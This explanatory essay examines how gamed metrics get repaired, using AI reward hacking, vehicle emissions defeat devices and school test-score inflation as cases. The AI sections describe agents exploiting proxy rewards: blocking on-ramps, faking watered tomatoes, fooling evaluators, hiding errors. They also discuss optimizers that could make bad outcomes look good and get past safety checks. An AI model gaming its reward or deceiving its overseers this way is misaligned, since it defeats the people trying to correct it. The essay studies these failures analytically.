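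One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. Extra resources do the most good when spent on revenue and quality, so the designers put those two in the proxy. The system raises them at the expense of the other two, and the total climbs to 20 when all four reach 5. If nobody changes the proxy, the system keeps going until diversity and well-being reach zero. Revenue and quality are then each about 7.1, and the total is about 14.1, lower than at the start.

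Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person gains as long as each check comes before the robot can leave the region where the current proxy is reliable. A robot that works ten times as fast can move ten times as far between checks, so it needs checks ten times as often. The reliable region also shrinks as the attributes become equally important, so if the interval between checks is fixed, the guarantee lapses before the world reaches its best state. The robot must also not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

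If the robot also leaves every omitted attribute untouched, a person who keeps choosing the right proxies can eventually reach the best possible state. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this requires measuring every attribute and how much it contributes to true value, and a person who could do that would hardly need a proxy. His objection also applies to the result about the frequency of checks, because the person must know which attributes matter most before choosing the proxy.

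Neth considers a less demanding strategy for a person who can tell only whether things are getting better or worse. They can let the system optimize the best proxy available, stop it when things get worse, and try to build a better proxy. Things might get worse immediately, so this doesn't guarantee an improvement on the starting point, but it limits the damage. The strategy fails if the exploit also hides the decline, as when Wentworth's developers stopped their software from reporting errors.

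### Learning a correction from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also require only judgments of better and worse. Their method has four steps:

1. A person writes a proxy reward, and training produces a policy, or way of acting, that scores well on it.
2. The person compares samples of that policy's behaviour with samples from a reference policy, which might imitate a few expert demonstrations.
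3. A neural network learns a correction to the proxy, so that the corrected reward agrees with the person's choices.
4. Training produces a new policy from the corrected reward, and the comparisons begin again.

When the proxy ranks two behaviours differently from the person, the correction could raise the reward for the one the person prefers or lower it for the other. The method favours lowering it, because most reward hacking comes from proxies that overvalue something. Where the rankings match, the method mostly leaves the proxy unchanged. Each correction in effect patches an exploit without anyone having to describe it in words.

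Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if a round of repair leaves the policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. If the reference were better, the person would have preferred it in the comparisons already made. The corrected reward would then rank it higher, and training would have moved away from the current policy. The proof assumes that the person judges without error how far each behaviour falls short of the ideal, that the comparisons cover everything either policy might do, that the corrected reward fits every judgment, and that training finds the best policy for that reward. The proof doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing, and its guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

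They tested the method in four simulations with known exploits. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omitted the political cost of lockdowns, so the policy kept strict restrictions even when infections were low. In the highway simulation, the proxy was average speed, and self-driving cars blocked an on-ramp so that other vehicles couldn't merge. In the third, an insulin controller sacrificed a diabetic patient's health to save money. In the last, a small grid world, an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes instead went to a spot that made them all look watered.

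In all four simulations, the repaired reward produced a policy better than the reference. The method also matched or beat every alternative that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested, including those that learned a reward from scratch. Several alternatives became erratic or got worse as they received more comparisons, because small changes in the reward caused large changes in behaviour. The same kind of sensitivity stops a lender's standard from settling.

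Two details limit what these results imply for stronger optimizers. First, the judgments came from a program with access to the true reward. It made occasional errors but knew which tomatoes were dry, whereas a person looking at the grid might have seen watered tomatoes and approved, as the evaluators did with the robot hand. Second, when the researchers trained for longer on the finished rewards, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually deteriorated in the insulin simulation, where the repair had been good enough only for the amount of optimization used during the loop.

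### Which conditions fail as optimizers improve

Alexander Pan and colleagues, who had used the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations to study reward hacking, found in 2022 that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, quotes the finding as evidence that AI raises the old problem of controlling someone who acts on another's behalf. The finding concerns proxies that nobody repairs, so it doesn't show that repair fails. But greater capability also makes the conditions that repair needs harder to meet.

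One condition is low sensitivity. In the credit simulation, halving the cost of altering a record doubles ε. For the lender, if e rises from 0.5 to 1, no stable standard exists. The share of people who react also matters. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that refitting can still converge under stronger reactions when part of the data doesn't respond to the rule. If only 40% of applicants react, with a strength of 1.2, the overall strength is 0.48 and the standard settles. If a cheap AI assistant then helps everyone react, the overall strength rises to 1.2 and the standard grows without end.

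Harm can become intolerable even before that point. The lender's standard settles at 10/(1 − e), and everything above 10 is inflation. That inflation is 10 points when e is 0.5, 40 when it is 0.8 and 90 when it is 0.9. Refitting converges in all three cases, but the harm grows without limit as e approaches 1, so repair can fall behind even though each round of it converges.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same rule always produces the same reaction. An optimizer that is still learning will find new responses to an old rule, so the stable point moves while the designer approaches it. A designer who refits quickly can follow a slow drift, but a sudden new exploit restores the gap or widens it. Similarly, the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has to check more often as the robot gets faster, and human institutions don't automatically speed up when the systems they oversee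 do.

The most serious failure would be losing the ability to judge outcomes. Neth's stopping rule, the comparisons used to correct a reward and Bowman's checks all depend on a person or tool recognizing when an outcome is worse. If an optimizer becomes good enough to make bad outcomes look good, the warning signs stop and the repair loop ends just as it would if the exploits were gone, so designers may mistake the failure for success. Failures of sensitivity and speed at least leave visible signs, such as a standard that keeps rising.

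Bowman expects both parts of his hypothesis to weaken for systems that reason much better than people. Developers may be unable to align them with existing methods, so the loop may not end. If it does end, the model may have got past the checks in a way that no human tester would have thought of. He hopes that developers will by then be able to use AI systems of roughly human ability for much of the safety research. Those systems would have to be trustworthy themselves, so repair at each level of capability would depend on repair having worked at the level below.

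## Vehicle emissions tests: from the laboratory to the road

For decades, regulators have repaired vehicle emissions tests while manufacturers' engineers have worked out how to pass them. This section focuses on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and carbon dioxide (CO2), which warms the climate. The EU eventually added a test on public roads for NOx but kept setting CO2 targets by laboratory results alone. The same manufacturers thus faced two kinds of repair at once, with different results.

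### How a laboratory cycle certifies a car

Before a manufacturer can sell a new model in the EU, a technician puts a sample car on rollers and drives it through a fixed schedule of speeds, called a driving cycle, while instruments analyse the exhaust. If emissions per kilometre stay within the legal limits, the authorities approve the model. For heavy trucks, technicians usually run the engine alone on a test bench. The EU's old cycle for cars, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), was run in a laboratory at 20 to 30°C. It took just under 20 minutes and covered about 11 km at an average speed of about 34 km/h.

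A fixed cycle makes results repeatable, so regulators can compare cars. But manufacturers also know in advance which conditions will count. An engineer can write software that detects the test and runs the emission controls at full strength only then. The software can detect the test, for instance, when the wheels are turning but the steering wheel stays still. Engineers can also tune the car to the cycle without detecting the test. In the NEDC, the car stood still for almost a quarter of the time, so a system that switches off the engine at a standstill saved more fuel in the test than it would for most drivers.

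Both the US and the EU ban defeat devices. The EU defines a defeat device as a part of the design that senses something such as temperature, speed or gear and adjusts the emission controls in response, making them less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The law makes an exception for devices needed to protect the engine from damage or accident and to keep the vehicle safe. Software that detects the test clearly falls under the ban, but courts have argued for years over cars whose controls work best in laboratory conditions.

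### Truck engines that changed mode on the highway

The US test for heavy diesel engines simulated stop-and-go city driving. On the highway, the computers in many engines switched to a mode that saved fuel but produced more NOx, according to DieselNet. The US Environmental Protection Agency counted 1.3 million such engines and said they emitted up to three times the normal level of NOx. The oldest dated from 1988, according to Truckinginfo. Because truck owners pay for fuel but not for pollution, manufacturers had a good commercial reason to favour this mode in driving conditions the test did not cover.

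In October 1998 the Justice Department announced that seven manufacturers would spend more than $1 billion to settle the charges, including an $83.4 million penalty. They also agreed to meet the 2004 emissions standards by October 2002. Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Engine Makers* reports that six of them, which made 95% of the heavy diesel engines sold in the country, continued to deny breaking any law. Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* records their complaint that the EPA had known about the test. If they were right, the exploit lasted ten years because nobody acted on it rather than because it was hard to find.

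The settlements added off-cycle limits, which capped an engine's NOx at 1.25 times the standard across a broad range of speeds and loads, including highway driving. This was a better patch than banning one highway mode, because it covered any software that had the same effect. But the limits applied only when an engine stayed in that range for at least 30 seconds and met several other conditions. When the EPA rewrote the rules in 2022, it found that less than a tenth of typical driving data qualified. Emissions were often high in the rest, for instance when the exhaust was too cool for the catalyst to work. The agency adopted a method that would count nearly all driving, starting with 2027 engines.

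The settlements also led a team at West Virginia University to pioneer portable emissions equipment for checking engines on the road. One member, the engineer David Carder, later led the group that exposed Volkswagen, according to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers' 1998 Battle With EPA*.

### Volkswagen

The 1998 patch applied to trucks, and authorities continued to certify cars in the laboratory. About a decade later, Volkswagen began selling diesels in the US with software that detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

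Carder's group found the excess emissions by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, had commissioned road tests of three diesel cars, expecting American models to be cleaner than European ones. In the group's results, published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted up to 35 times the US limit for NOx on the road and a Passat up to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel could meet it in ordinary driving.

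Volkswagen blamed technical faults and issued a software update in December 2014. California's regulators retested the cars, found that the update had not solved the problem, and refused to approve the next year's models. In September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* reports that 11 million cars worldwide had the software. By July 2022 the scandal had cost the company more than 32 billion euros, according to Insurance Journal's *VW Sees EU Top Court Ruling Against Its Emissions Software as Confirmation* (2022).

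Volkswagen's exploit was similar to the one that regulators had punished in 1998, so the earlier fines and publicity had not deterred the company. Regulators had known for 16 years that software could do this, but they did not routinely measure cars' emissions outside the laboratory.

### A longer cycle and a test on the road

The EU began two repairs to its emissions tests in September 2017. The first was a new laboratory cycle, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 km and reaches higher speeds than the old cycle. The car stands still for only about an eighth of the time, and technicians must follow stricter rules when preparing it. The second was a Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test. A technician attaches portable equipment to the car and drives it for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on country roads and on motorways. Because the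 route and traffic vary, there is no fixed driving pattern for software to match.

The EU allowed cars to emit more in the road test than in the laboratory. The laboratory limit for NOx from a new diesel car was 80 mg/km, and the road limit was at first 2.1 times that, or 168 mg/km. From 2020, the road limit for new models was 1.43 times the laboratory limit, or 114 mg/km. Part of the allowance reflected the lower accuracy of portable instruments, and part gave manufacturers time to adapt. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the allowance as an unlawful weakening of the limit, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that the cities were not entitled to bring the case.

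Even the weaker ceiling was a large improvement. In 2014 the ICCT pooled road tests of 15 modern diesel cars and found that they emitted about seven times the 80 mg/km limit on average, or roughly 560 mg/km. A car that only just passed the first version of the RDE test emitted 70% less than that. In road measurements, diesels approved under RDE generally emitted far less than the older cars, and often less than 80 mg/km. The comparison is inexact because the ICCT sample was small and the RDE rules exclude the harshest driving.

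The full requirements of the road test apply only between 0 and 30°C. Technicians divide the measured emissions by 1.6 for trips between −7 and 0°C or between 30 and 35°C, and trips in colder or hotter weather don't count. The rules also exclude very aggressive driving and high altitudes. A manufacturer can still save money by relaxing the emissions controls in these conditions, but they make up a much smaller part of ordinary driving than the conditions that a 20-minute laboratory cycle leaves out.

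### Controls that weaken in the cold

Millions of diesels built before the road test remained in use, and Volkswagen had to repair its own with a software update, which led to another dispute. These engines reduce NOx by recirculating some of the exhaust through the cylinders, which lowers the combustion temperature. Agence Europe's *'Dieselgate', Court of Justice of EU rules Volkswagen's software update illegal* reports that the updated cars met European standards only at outside temperatures between 15 and 33°C. Outside this range, recirculation fell steadily to zero. The laboratory temperature was well within the range, but much of Europe is colder than 15°C for most of the year. Germany's vehicle regulator had approved the update, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

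In July 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the update was itself a defeat device. The ban covers software that weakens emission controls "at normal temperatures during most of the year" (*Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control*, 2022). The court held that the exception for protecting the engine applies only to immediate risks that make driving dangerous, and never to a device that would have to operate for most of the year. According to Energy Daily, Volkswagen responded that its temperature windows remained permissible.

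In July 2026, an English judge adopted a much narrower definition of a defeat device in a case that about 1.6 million vehicle owners had brought against several manufacturers. The trial examined 20 sample vehicles, as Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports. The High Court's summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), defines a defeat device as one that senses the test and has the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during it. Owners could not win simply by showing that the controls weakened outside the test, where both sides agreed the limits did not apply. Most of the allegations failed, but the judge found against one Mercedes device and a strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. She added that a broader definition would have caught more devices, including some in every lead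 manufacturer's cars, but that most allegations would still have failed.

In October the High Court refused the owners permission to appeal, as Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports. Their lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026).

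The English reading of the ban leaves open a nearest unblocked strategy. Cars may not be designed to detect the test, but manufacturers may still design emissions controls that work best in the test's conditions. The EU court's reading closes that option, but judges then have to decide for each design, years after the cars were sold, whether the engine needed protection. The road test avoids most of this argument for newer cars, because a diesel that emits too much at 5°C can fail whatever its designers intended.

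### The gap between official and real CO2

For CO2, the EU relied mainly on improving the test cycle. Since 2009 it has set manufacturers targets for the average CO2 emissions of the new cars they sell, and only official test values count towards them. According to the ICCT report *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than in the test under the NEDC test cycle. For cars registered in 2016, the gap was about 37%.

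The targets therefore reduced emissions less than they appeared to. According to ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024), the official average for combustion and hybrid cars fell by 28 g/km between 2009 and 2022, from 146 to 118, with both figures in NEDC terms. Real emissions fell by only about 10 g/km, from 172 to 162.

The gap had several causes. Manufacturers could start the test with a full battery, choose tyres that rolled easily and use every tolerance in the rules. Unlike Volkswagen's software, much of this was legal, and banning any one practice would have narrowed the gap by only a few grams.

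The WLTP removed much of the error at once. Earlier ICCT studies, based on fuel logs that drivers post on a German website, put the gap at about 8% for cars registered in 2018, rising to 14% for those registered in 2022. Díaz and colleagues used a newer version of the same logs and found a gap of 11 to 12% for 2021 to 2023, also rising. The logs come from volunteers, who may not represent ordinary drivers.

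A better audit measure became available in 2021, when the EU began requiring new cars to carry meters that record fuel use and distance travelled. Manufacturers read the meters, mostly during repairs and maintenance, and since 2023 national inspectors have read them too. The European Environment Agency publishes the results, and its latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans registered from 2021 to 2024. From the meters of about 8 million cars, excluding plug-in hybrids, Díaz and colleagues calculate a gap of 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy* gives early official estimates of 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels.

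A rise of one percentage point in two years is weak evidence of gaming, since a change in the mix of cars or in driving habits could produce it. The long rise under the NEDC is much stronger evidence. The WLTP narrowed the gap but kept the incentive that had widened it, because manufacturers still earn credit for the laboratory result.

The switch to the WLTP test cycle created a new exploit, in which manufacturers could gain by overstating emissions instead of understating them. The EU planned to set future targets as a percentage cut from manufacturers' first WLTP results, so a high starting value would make later targets easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission found that manufacturers were declaring higher emissions than their own tests had measured, and it had the rules changed so that the starting point would depend on measured values. This fix was quick and apparently effective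 because the Commission could compare two numbers it already had.

### Plug-in hybrids

The largest remaining gap is for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel. The test measures a car's CO2 emissions in both modes, but the official value also depends on a "utility factor" U, the share of distance that owners are assumed to drive on the battery. The official value is U times the emissions in battery mode plus (1 − U) times the emissions in fuel mode.

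Suppose a car emits nothing on the battery and 160 g/km on fuel. With a utility factor of 85%, its official value is 24 g/km. If its owner covers only a quarter of the distance on the battery, it emits 120 g/km, five times the official value. Improving the driving cycle would not reveal this error, because the car may perform on the rollers exactly as its manufacturer says.

Using data from the meters, Díaz and colleagues find that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265% more than their official values, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401% more. Newer figures come from the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E), which analysed the agency's data on 220,000 cars. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* finds that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 g/km on the road, against 24 g/km in the test. Conventional combustion cars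 averaged 169 g/km, so the plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less. Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles in real-world driving*, which covers about a million cars, similarly finds that plug-in hybrids burn 5.9 litres per 100 km, compared with about 7 for combustion cars.

Manufacturers can lower a car's official emissions without deceiving anyone. The rules assume that cars with a longer electric range cover more of their distance on the battery, so fitting a bigger battery lowers the official value whether or not owners charge it. According to T&E, average electric range rose by 25% between the 2021 and 2023 models, yet real emissions rose by 5%. From 2023 to 2024, the official average fell from 28 to 24 g/km while the real average rose from 138 to 145 g/km.

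Sales of electric cars also hide the weakness of the official figures. Díaz and colleagues estimate that the official average for all new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by 15%. Among cars with a combustion engine, the official average fell by 16% and real emissions by 1%. The CO2 targets encouraged manufacturers to sell battery cars, which have no exhaust emissions, but did very little to reduce real emissions from cars with engines.

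### Euro 7 and a postponed correction

The EU's newest emissions standard, Euro 7, began to apply to new models of cars and vans on 29 November 2026 and will cover all new cars and vans a year later, according to RAC's *Euro 7 emissions standard*. It mostly keeps the previous standard's exhaust limits, though Energynomics notes stricter requirements for particles. The main changes are to what regulators measure and for how long. Cars must meet the limits for up to 160,000 km or eight years, and the rules now also cover brakes, tyres and battery wear. New models must also monitor their own exhaust emissions and send their fuel data to the manufacturer wirelessly, so regulators will no longer have to wait for a garage visit.

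The EU planned to correct the utility factor in two steps, the first starting in 2025 and the second on 29 November 2026. Cars registered in 2024 predate both steps, so their sixfold gap does not show that the correction failed. The day before the second step was due, the Commission proposed to postpone it until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). The delay would apply immediately, but member states and the European Parliament can still object.

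The Commission argues that the delay will give manufacturers time to invest and will encourage longer electric ranges. A longer range cuts emissions if owners use it, but the meter data suggest that many don't. The freeze would also protect the very cars that the formula already credits most.

The delay also weakens any argument that better detection is enough, because regulators already know that the factor is wrong and by roughly how much, and they have a replacement ready. An optimizer that cannot find a new exploit can still try to persuade the metric's designer to leave an old one open. Manufacturers had lobbied against the replacement, and Volkswagen and others were urging more flexible targets as Chinese competitors gained ground.

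### What measuring real use changes

Refining the test cycle made it more realistic, but manufacturers could still see all of it in advance. The RDE road test is harder to tune for because a car has to pass on many possible trips, and the cheapest way to do that is often to fit controls that work nearly all the time. Of these repairs, the RDE test came closest to preventing a whole class of exploits. The off-cycle limits for trucks shifted the problem to the types of driving they excluded, and the largest remaining CO2 error under the WLTP came from an assumption about owners.

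However, some of the difference between NOx and CO2 has nothing to do with the tests. A diesel can remove most of its NOx with a catalyst and a tank of urea solution, whereas a car's CO2 depends directly on how much fuel it burns. Manufacturers might have found NOx easier to cut than CO2 under any serious test, especially after the Volkswagen scandal.

Fuel meters record how millions of owners drive, while a road test covers only a few trips by technicians. But the meters don't measure NOx, and they cannot show whether a high reading comes from the car or from the way people drive it. Owners can also refuse to let inspectors collect their data. The European Union has deferred the requirement for battery cars until 2030, so for now drivers have no comparable check on the advertised consumption of the cars that are replacing diesels.

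So far the fuel meters have been reliable partly because manufacturers gain nothing from a low reading. This may change, because EU law requires the Commission to study whether, from 2030, it could use the meter data to adjust each manufacturer's CO2 performance. That would give manufacturers, who build the meters and collect much of the data, a reason to make the meters under-report. Regulators could check a sample of the readings against the fuel that drivers buy. Manufacturers would also have a reason to get owners to charge their plug-in hybrids, perhaps with cheap electricity or dashboard reminders, which would improve their CO2 performance by cutting real emissions.

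## School accountability: successive reforms of exam-based measures

Governments judge schools partly by exam results. American states have attached bonuses, public ratings and the threat of closure to their own tests, and the British government publishes exam results for secondary schools in England. Both countries have changed these measures repeatedly since the 1990s. Researchers can estimate how much of a rise in American state scores reflects learning by comparing it with results on a national test that carries no rewards.

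### Why scores can rise faster than learning

Score inflation is a gain on a high-stakes test that does not carry over to other measures of the same learning. It can happen because a test covers only a sample of a subject. Suppose a maths curriculum has 100 topics, the test always draws on the same 40, and pupils know 60% of the material in every topic. Their school then shifts lesson time to those 40 topics. Pupils' knowledge of them rises to 80%, while their knowledge of the other 60 falls to 50%. The test score rises by 20 points, but knowledge of the whole curriculum rises by only 2.

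A school can respond to a test by teaching more, for instance through longer hours or extra help for pupils who are behind. This raises both scores and learning. It can also coach pupils in the topics and question formats that are common on the test, as in the example, or its staff can cheat, for instance by changing wrong answers on pupils' answer sheets. Coaching and cheating are exploits, though coaching usually involves some real learning too.

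The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which dates from 1969, is an audit measure. Trained administrators, not classroom teachers, give it to samples of pupils. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover more of a subject than an ordinary test. Teachers and schools receive no scores, so they gain little by coaching for it. The difference between a state's gain on its own test and its gain on NAEP is a rough estimate of score inflation. It is rough because the tests differ in content and pupils may not try hard on NAEP, although constant low effort would not affect the trend.

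### Kentucky and Texas

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a test called KIRIS, with cash rewards for schools that improved and sanctions for those that declined. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether gains on the test were real. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move a middle-ranked pupil to the 77th percentile. Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP, a national test, did not improve. Maths scores rose on both tests, but about four times as much on KIRIS.

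Education Week (1998) reported that researchers who reviewed KIRIS, Kentucky's test, would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state made changes that would delay teachers' bonuses by at least two years. The state legislature voted that year to replace the test.

In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the scores affected evaluations of teachers and principals. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and the state published the questions afterwards. Each year's new questions closely resembled the old ones in format and content, so schools could prepare by practising on past tests.

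*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the TAAS with NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the TAAS, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by about 0.13 to 0.15, much as they did in the rest of the country. On the TAAS, black and Hispanic pupils also appeared to be catching up with white pupils, while the gaps on NAEP widened slightly. Klein and colleagues thought narrow test preparation was a plausible cause, perhaps concentrated in schools with many poor and minority pupils, but they did not establish it.

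Klein and colleagues gave other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the TAAS maths test tended to do well on another maths test, with a correlation of 0.46. The correlation between schools' average scores on the same two tests was only 0.02, although averaging usually strengthens such a relationship. One would expect this pattern if schools differed greatly in how much they coached for the TAAS. But 20 schools from one part of the state are a small sample, and the researchers declined to generalize from them.

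Their paper appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election and seemed to contradict another RAND team, which had celebrated Texas's gains on NAEP, according to Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because some Texas pupils probably did learn more, although the TAAS exaggerated the improvement. The state's fourth-grade maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain.

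A new test removes score inflation only until schools get used to it. Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing*, followed a large school district that switched to a different commercial test. Third-graders' average maths score fell by about half a school year, then climbed back to its old level within four years. When the researchers gave the old test to a sample of pupils, the sample scored about half a year lower than pupils had when the district still used that test, so the recovery had come mostly from learning the new one.

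### Cheating in Chicago

In 1996, Chicago began holding back low-scoring pupils and putting low-scoring schools on probation. In *Rotten Apples*, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) searched years of the city's test records for two signs of cheating: class scores that jumped and then fell back the next year, and unlikely patterns of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers or pupils missing easy questions but getting hard ones right. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that it became more common when incentives increased.

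In 2002 the city let them test the method by retesting students in more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged but held up in classes with large gains and no suspicious answers, so the method could distinguish cheating from good teaching. A teacher who knew how the method worked could avoid leaving such obvious patterns, but would find it harder to prepare for a retest given by someone else.

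### Pass rates, growth and the 2015 law

The federal No Child Left Behind Act, passed in 2001, extended school sanctions to every state. It required states to raise the share of pupils who were "proficient" in reading and maths to 100% by 2014. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, describe several rules meant to prevent schools from gaming the measure. A school had to meet its target for each large enough group, such as low-income pupils, so that high scores in other groups could not hide low scores in that one. At least 95% of each group had to take the test, so schools could not simply keep weak pupils at home.

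A pass rate changes only when a pupil crosses the pass mark, so a teacher who can raise one pupil's score by five points gains a pass if that pupil is three points below the mark but not if the pupil is 30 points below. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach compared Chicago pupils tested soon after a reform with pupils who had similar earlier scores but took the same test before it. After both the 1996 reform and the federal law, scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils did not gain, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The pass mark influenced which pupils received help, whether or not the middle group's gains were inflated.

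States also made the targets easier to meet. In one of Ho and Polikoff's examples, half of a school's 100 pupils are proficient and the target is 75%. Under the Safe Harbor provision, the school could still comply by reducing the number of pupils who weren't proficient by a tenth, so only five more pupils had to pass. California also allowed for statistical uncertainty, which reduced that number to two. Two-thirds of California's schools relied on Safe Harbor for at least one target in 2011. Kentucky's choices about group size and uncertainty cut the number of schools that missed their targets by 75% compared with stricter rules. The states designed much of the metric by which the public judged their schools, so they had their own reason to loosen it.

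Scores also continued to inflate. In New York, the share of pupils who passed the state's maths tests rose from about 66% in 2006 to 86% in 2009, while the state's NAEP scores barely moved. The state raised the pass mark in 2010, and the share fell to 61%. This made "proficient" more meaningful, but schools still had the same reasons to coach pupils for the test.

From 2011 the federal government released states from some of the law's requirements if they counted growth in pupils' scores as well as pass rates. About a quarter of states also gave partial credit for results below the pass mark. These changes gave schools a reason to help pupils far from the mark. But growth is measured with the same tests, so coaching and cheating can raise it too. Measuring growth also rewards a low starting score. If one teacher inflates a class's results, the class will appear to make little progress under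 the next teacher.

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 broadened the measures further. States must now count graduation rates, progress in learning English and at least one other indicator, for which most chose chronic absence. Many high schools also receive credit for pupils who earn industry credentials, which gives them a reason to prefer the easy ones. The law reduced the share of schools facing sanctions to roughly the bottom 5%, plus high schools with low graduation rates, which weakened the incentive to inflate scores in most schools. However, reviewers found that most state plans gave almost no weight to the results of separate groups of pupils. This may have reopened an old exploit, in which a school is rated well even though one group does badly.

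Removing the stakes would probably reduce learning somewhat. Ho and Polikoff note that, in early research, publishing results without consequences did not bring the improvements that consequences did. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) compared states that already had sanctions with states that first adopted them under the law. It found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores on NAEP by about 0.23 standard deviations but had no clear effect on reading. Schools were not rewarded for NAEP scores, so coaching is an unlikely explanation for the maths gain.

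Adult outcomes are even harder for a school to fake. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), David Deming and colleagues followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s. Pupils whose schools were at risk of the lowest rating were later more likely to complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25. In schools under pressure to win a higher rating, pupils did not benefit overall, and low-scoring pupils went on to earn less. The same tests and formula helped some pupils and harmed others, depending on which rating threshold their school was near.

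### England's headline measure

Pupils in England take exams called GCSEs at 16, usually in eight or more subjects. From 1992, the main figure in the government's school tables was the share of pupils with at least five GCSEs at grade C or above. As in Chicago, pupils near the pass mark mattered most to a school's figure. David Gillborn and Deborah Youdell's *Rationing Education* (2000) described two London schools that concentrated their help on pupils at the border between grades C and D.

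Schools could also choose easier courses. The tables counted some vocational qualifications as several GCSEs. One common course counted as four, so a pupil who passed it needed only one more good GCSE to reach the five-pass standard. In 2006 the government began publishing a stricter figure that required the five passes to include English and maths, but vocational courses could still supply the other three. According to government figures, pupils took about 15,000 of these vocational qualifications in 2004 and 575,000 in 2010.

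Between 2006 and 2012, the share of pupils with five good passes in any subjects rose from about 59% to more than 80%, and the share whose passes included English and maths rose from about 46% to 59%. England's average maths score in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, was almost the same in both years. The 2006 repair therefore reduced inflation but did not stop it.

In 2011 a government-commissioned review by Alison Wolf, an expert on vocational education, concluded that the league tables had encouraged schools to put pupils on courses with little value to employers or colleges. From 2014, no qualification counted as more than one GCSE, and the government cut the number of qualifications approved as GCSE equivalents from more than 3,000 to about 125. The share of pupils with five good passes in any subjects fell from about 82% to about 64% in one year. Some of this fall came from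 a separate rule that counted only a pupil's first attempt at an exam, which discouraged schools from entering pupils early and repeatedly. The patch cycle lasted about a decade, but slow detection had little to do with this, because official statistics had shown schools' use of the equivalents for years.

### Progress 8

In 2016 the government replaced the pass-mark figure with Progress 8. It adds up each pupil's grades in eight slots and compares the total with the national average for pupils who had similar results at age 11. English and maths count double, three slots are for subjects from a list of academic subjects, and three are open to other approved qualifications. A school gains as much by helping a pupil rise from a 2 to a 3 as from a 4 to a 5, so the special reward for raising pupils across the C/D border is gone.

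The open slots gave schools a new incentive to enter pupils for the European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL), a certificate in basic office software that counted as a GCSE and could be taught in a few days. Pupils generally got much better grades in it than in their GCSEs. More than 100,000 pupils took it in 2016, roughly four times as many as the year before. The government removed it from the tables from 2018. This patch cycle lasted a few years, compared with about ten for the earlier equivalents, perhaps because officials had seen the pattern before and already had an approved list they could remove the licence from.

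Progress 8 also made the exploit spread, because it compares each school with the national average, so a school that avoided the licence fell behind when others adopted it. The comparison also hides inflation across the country. If every school coaches equally well, the average Progress 8 score stays close to zero and no school's position changes.

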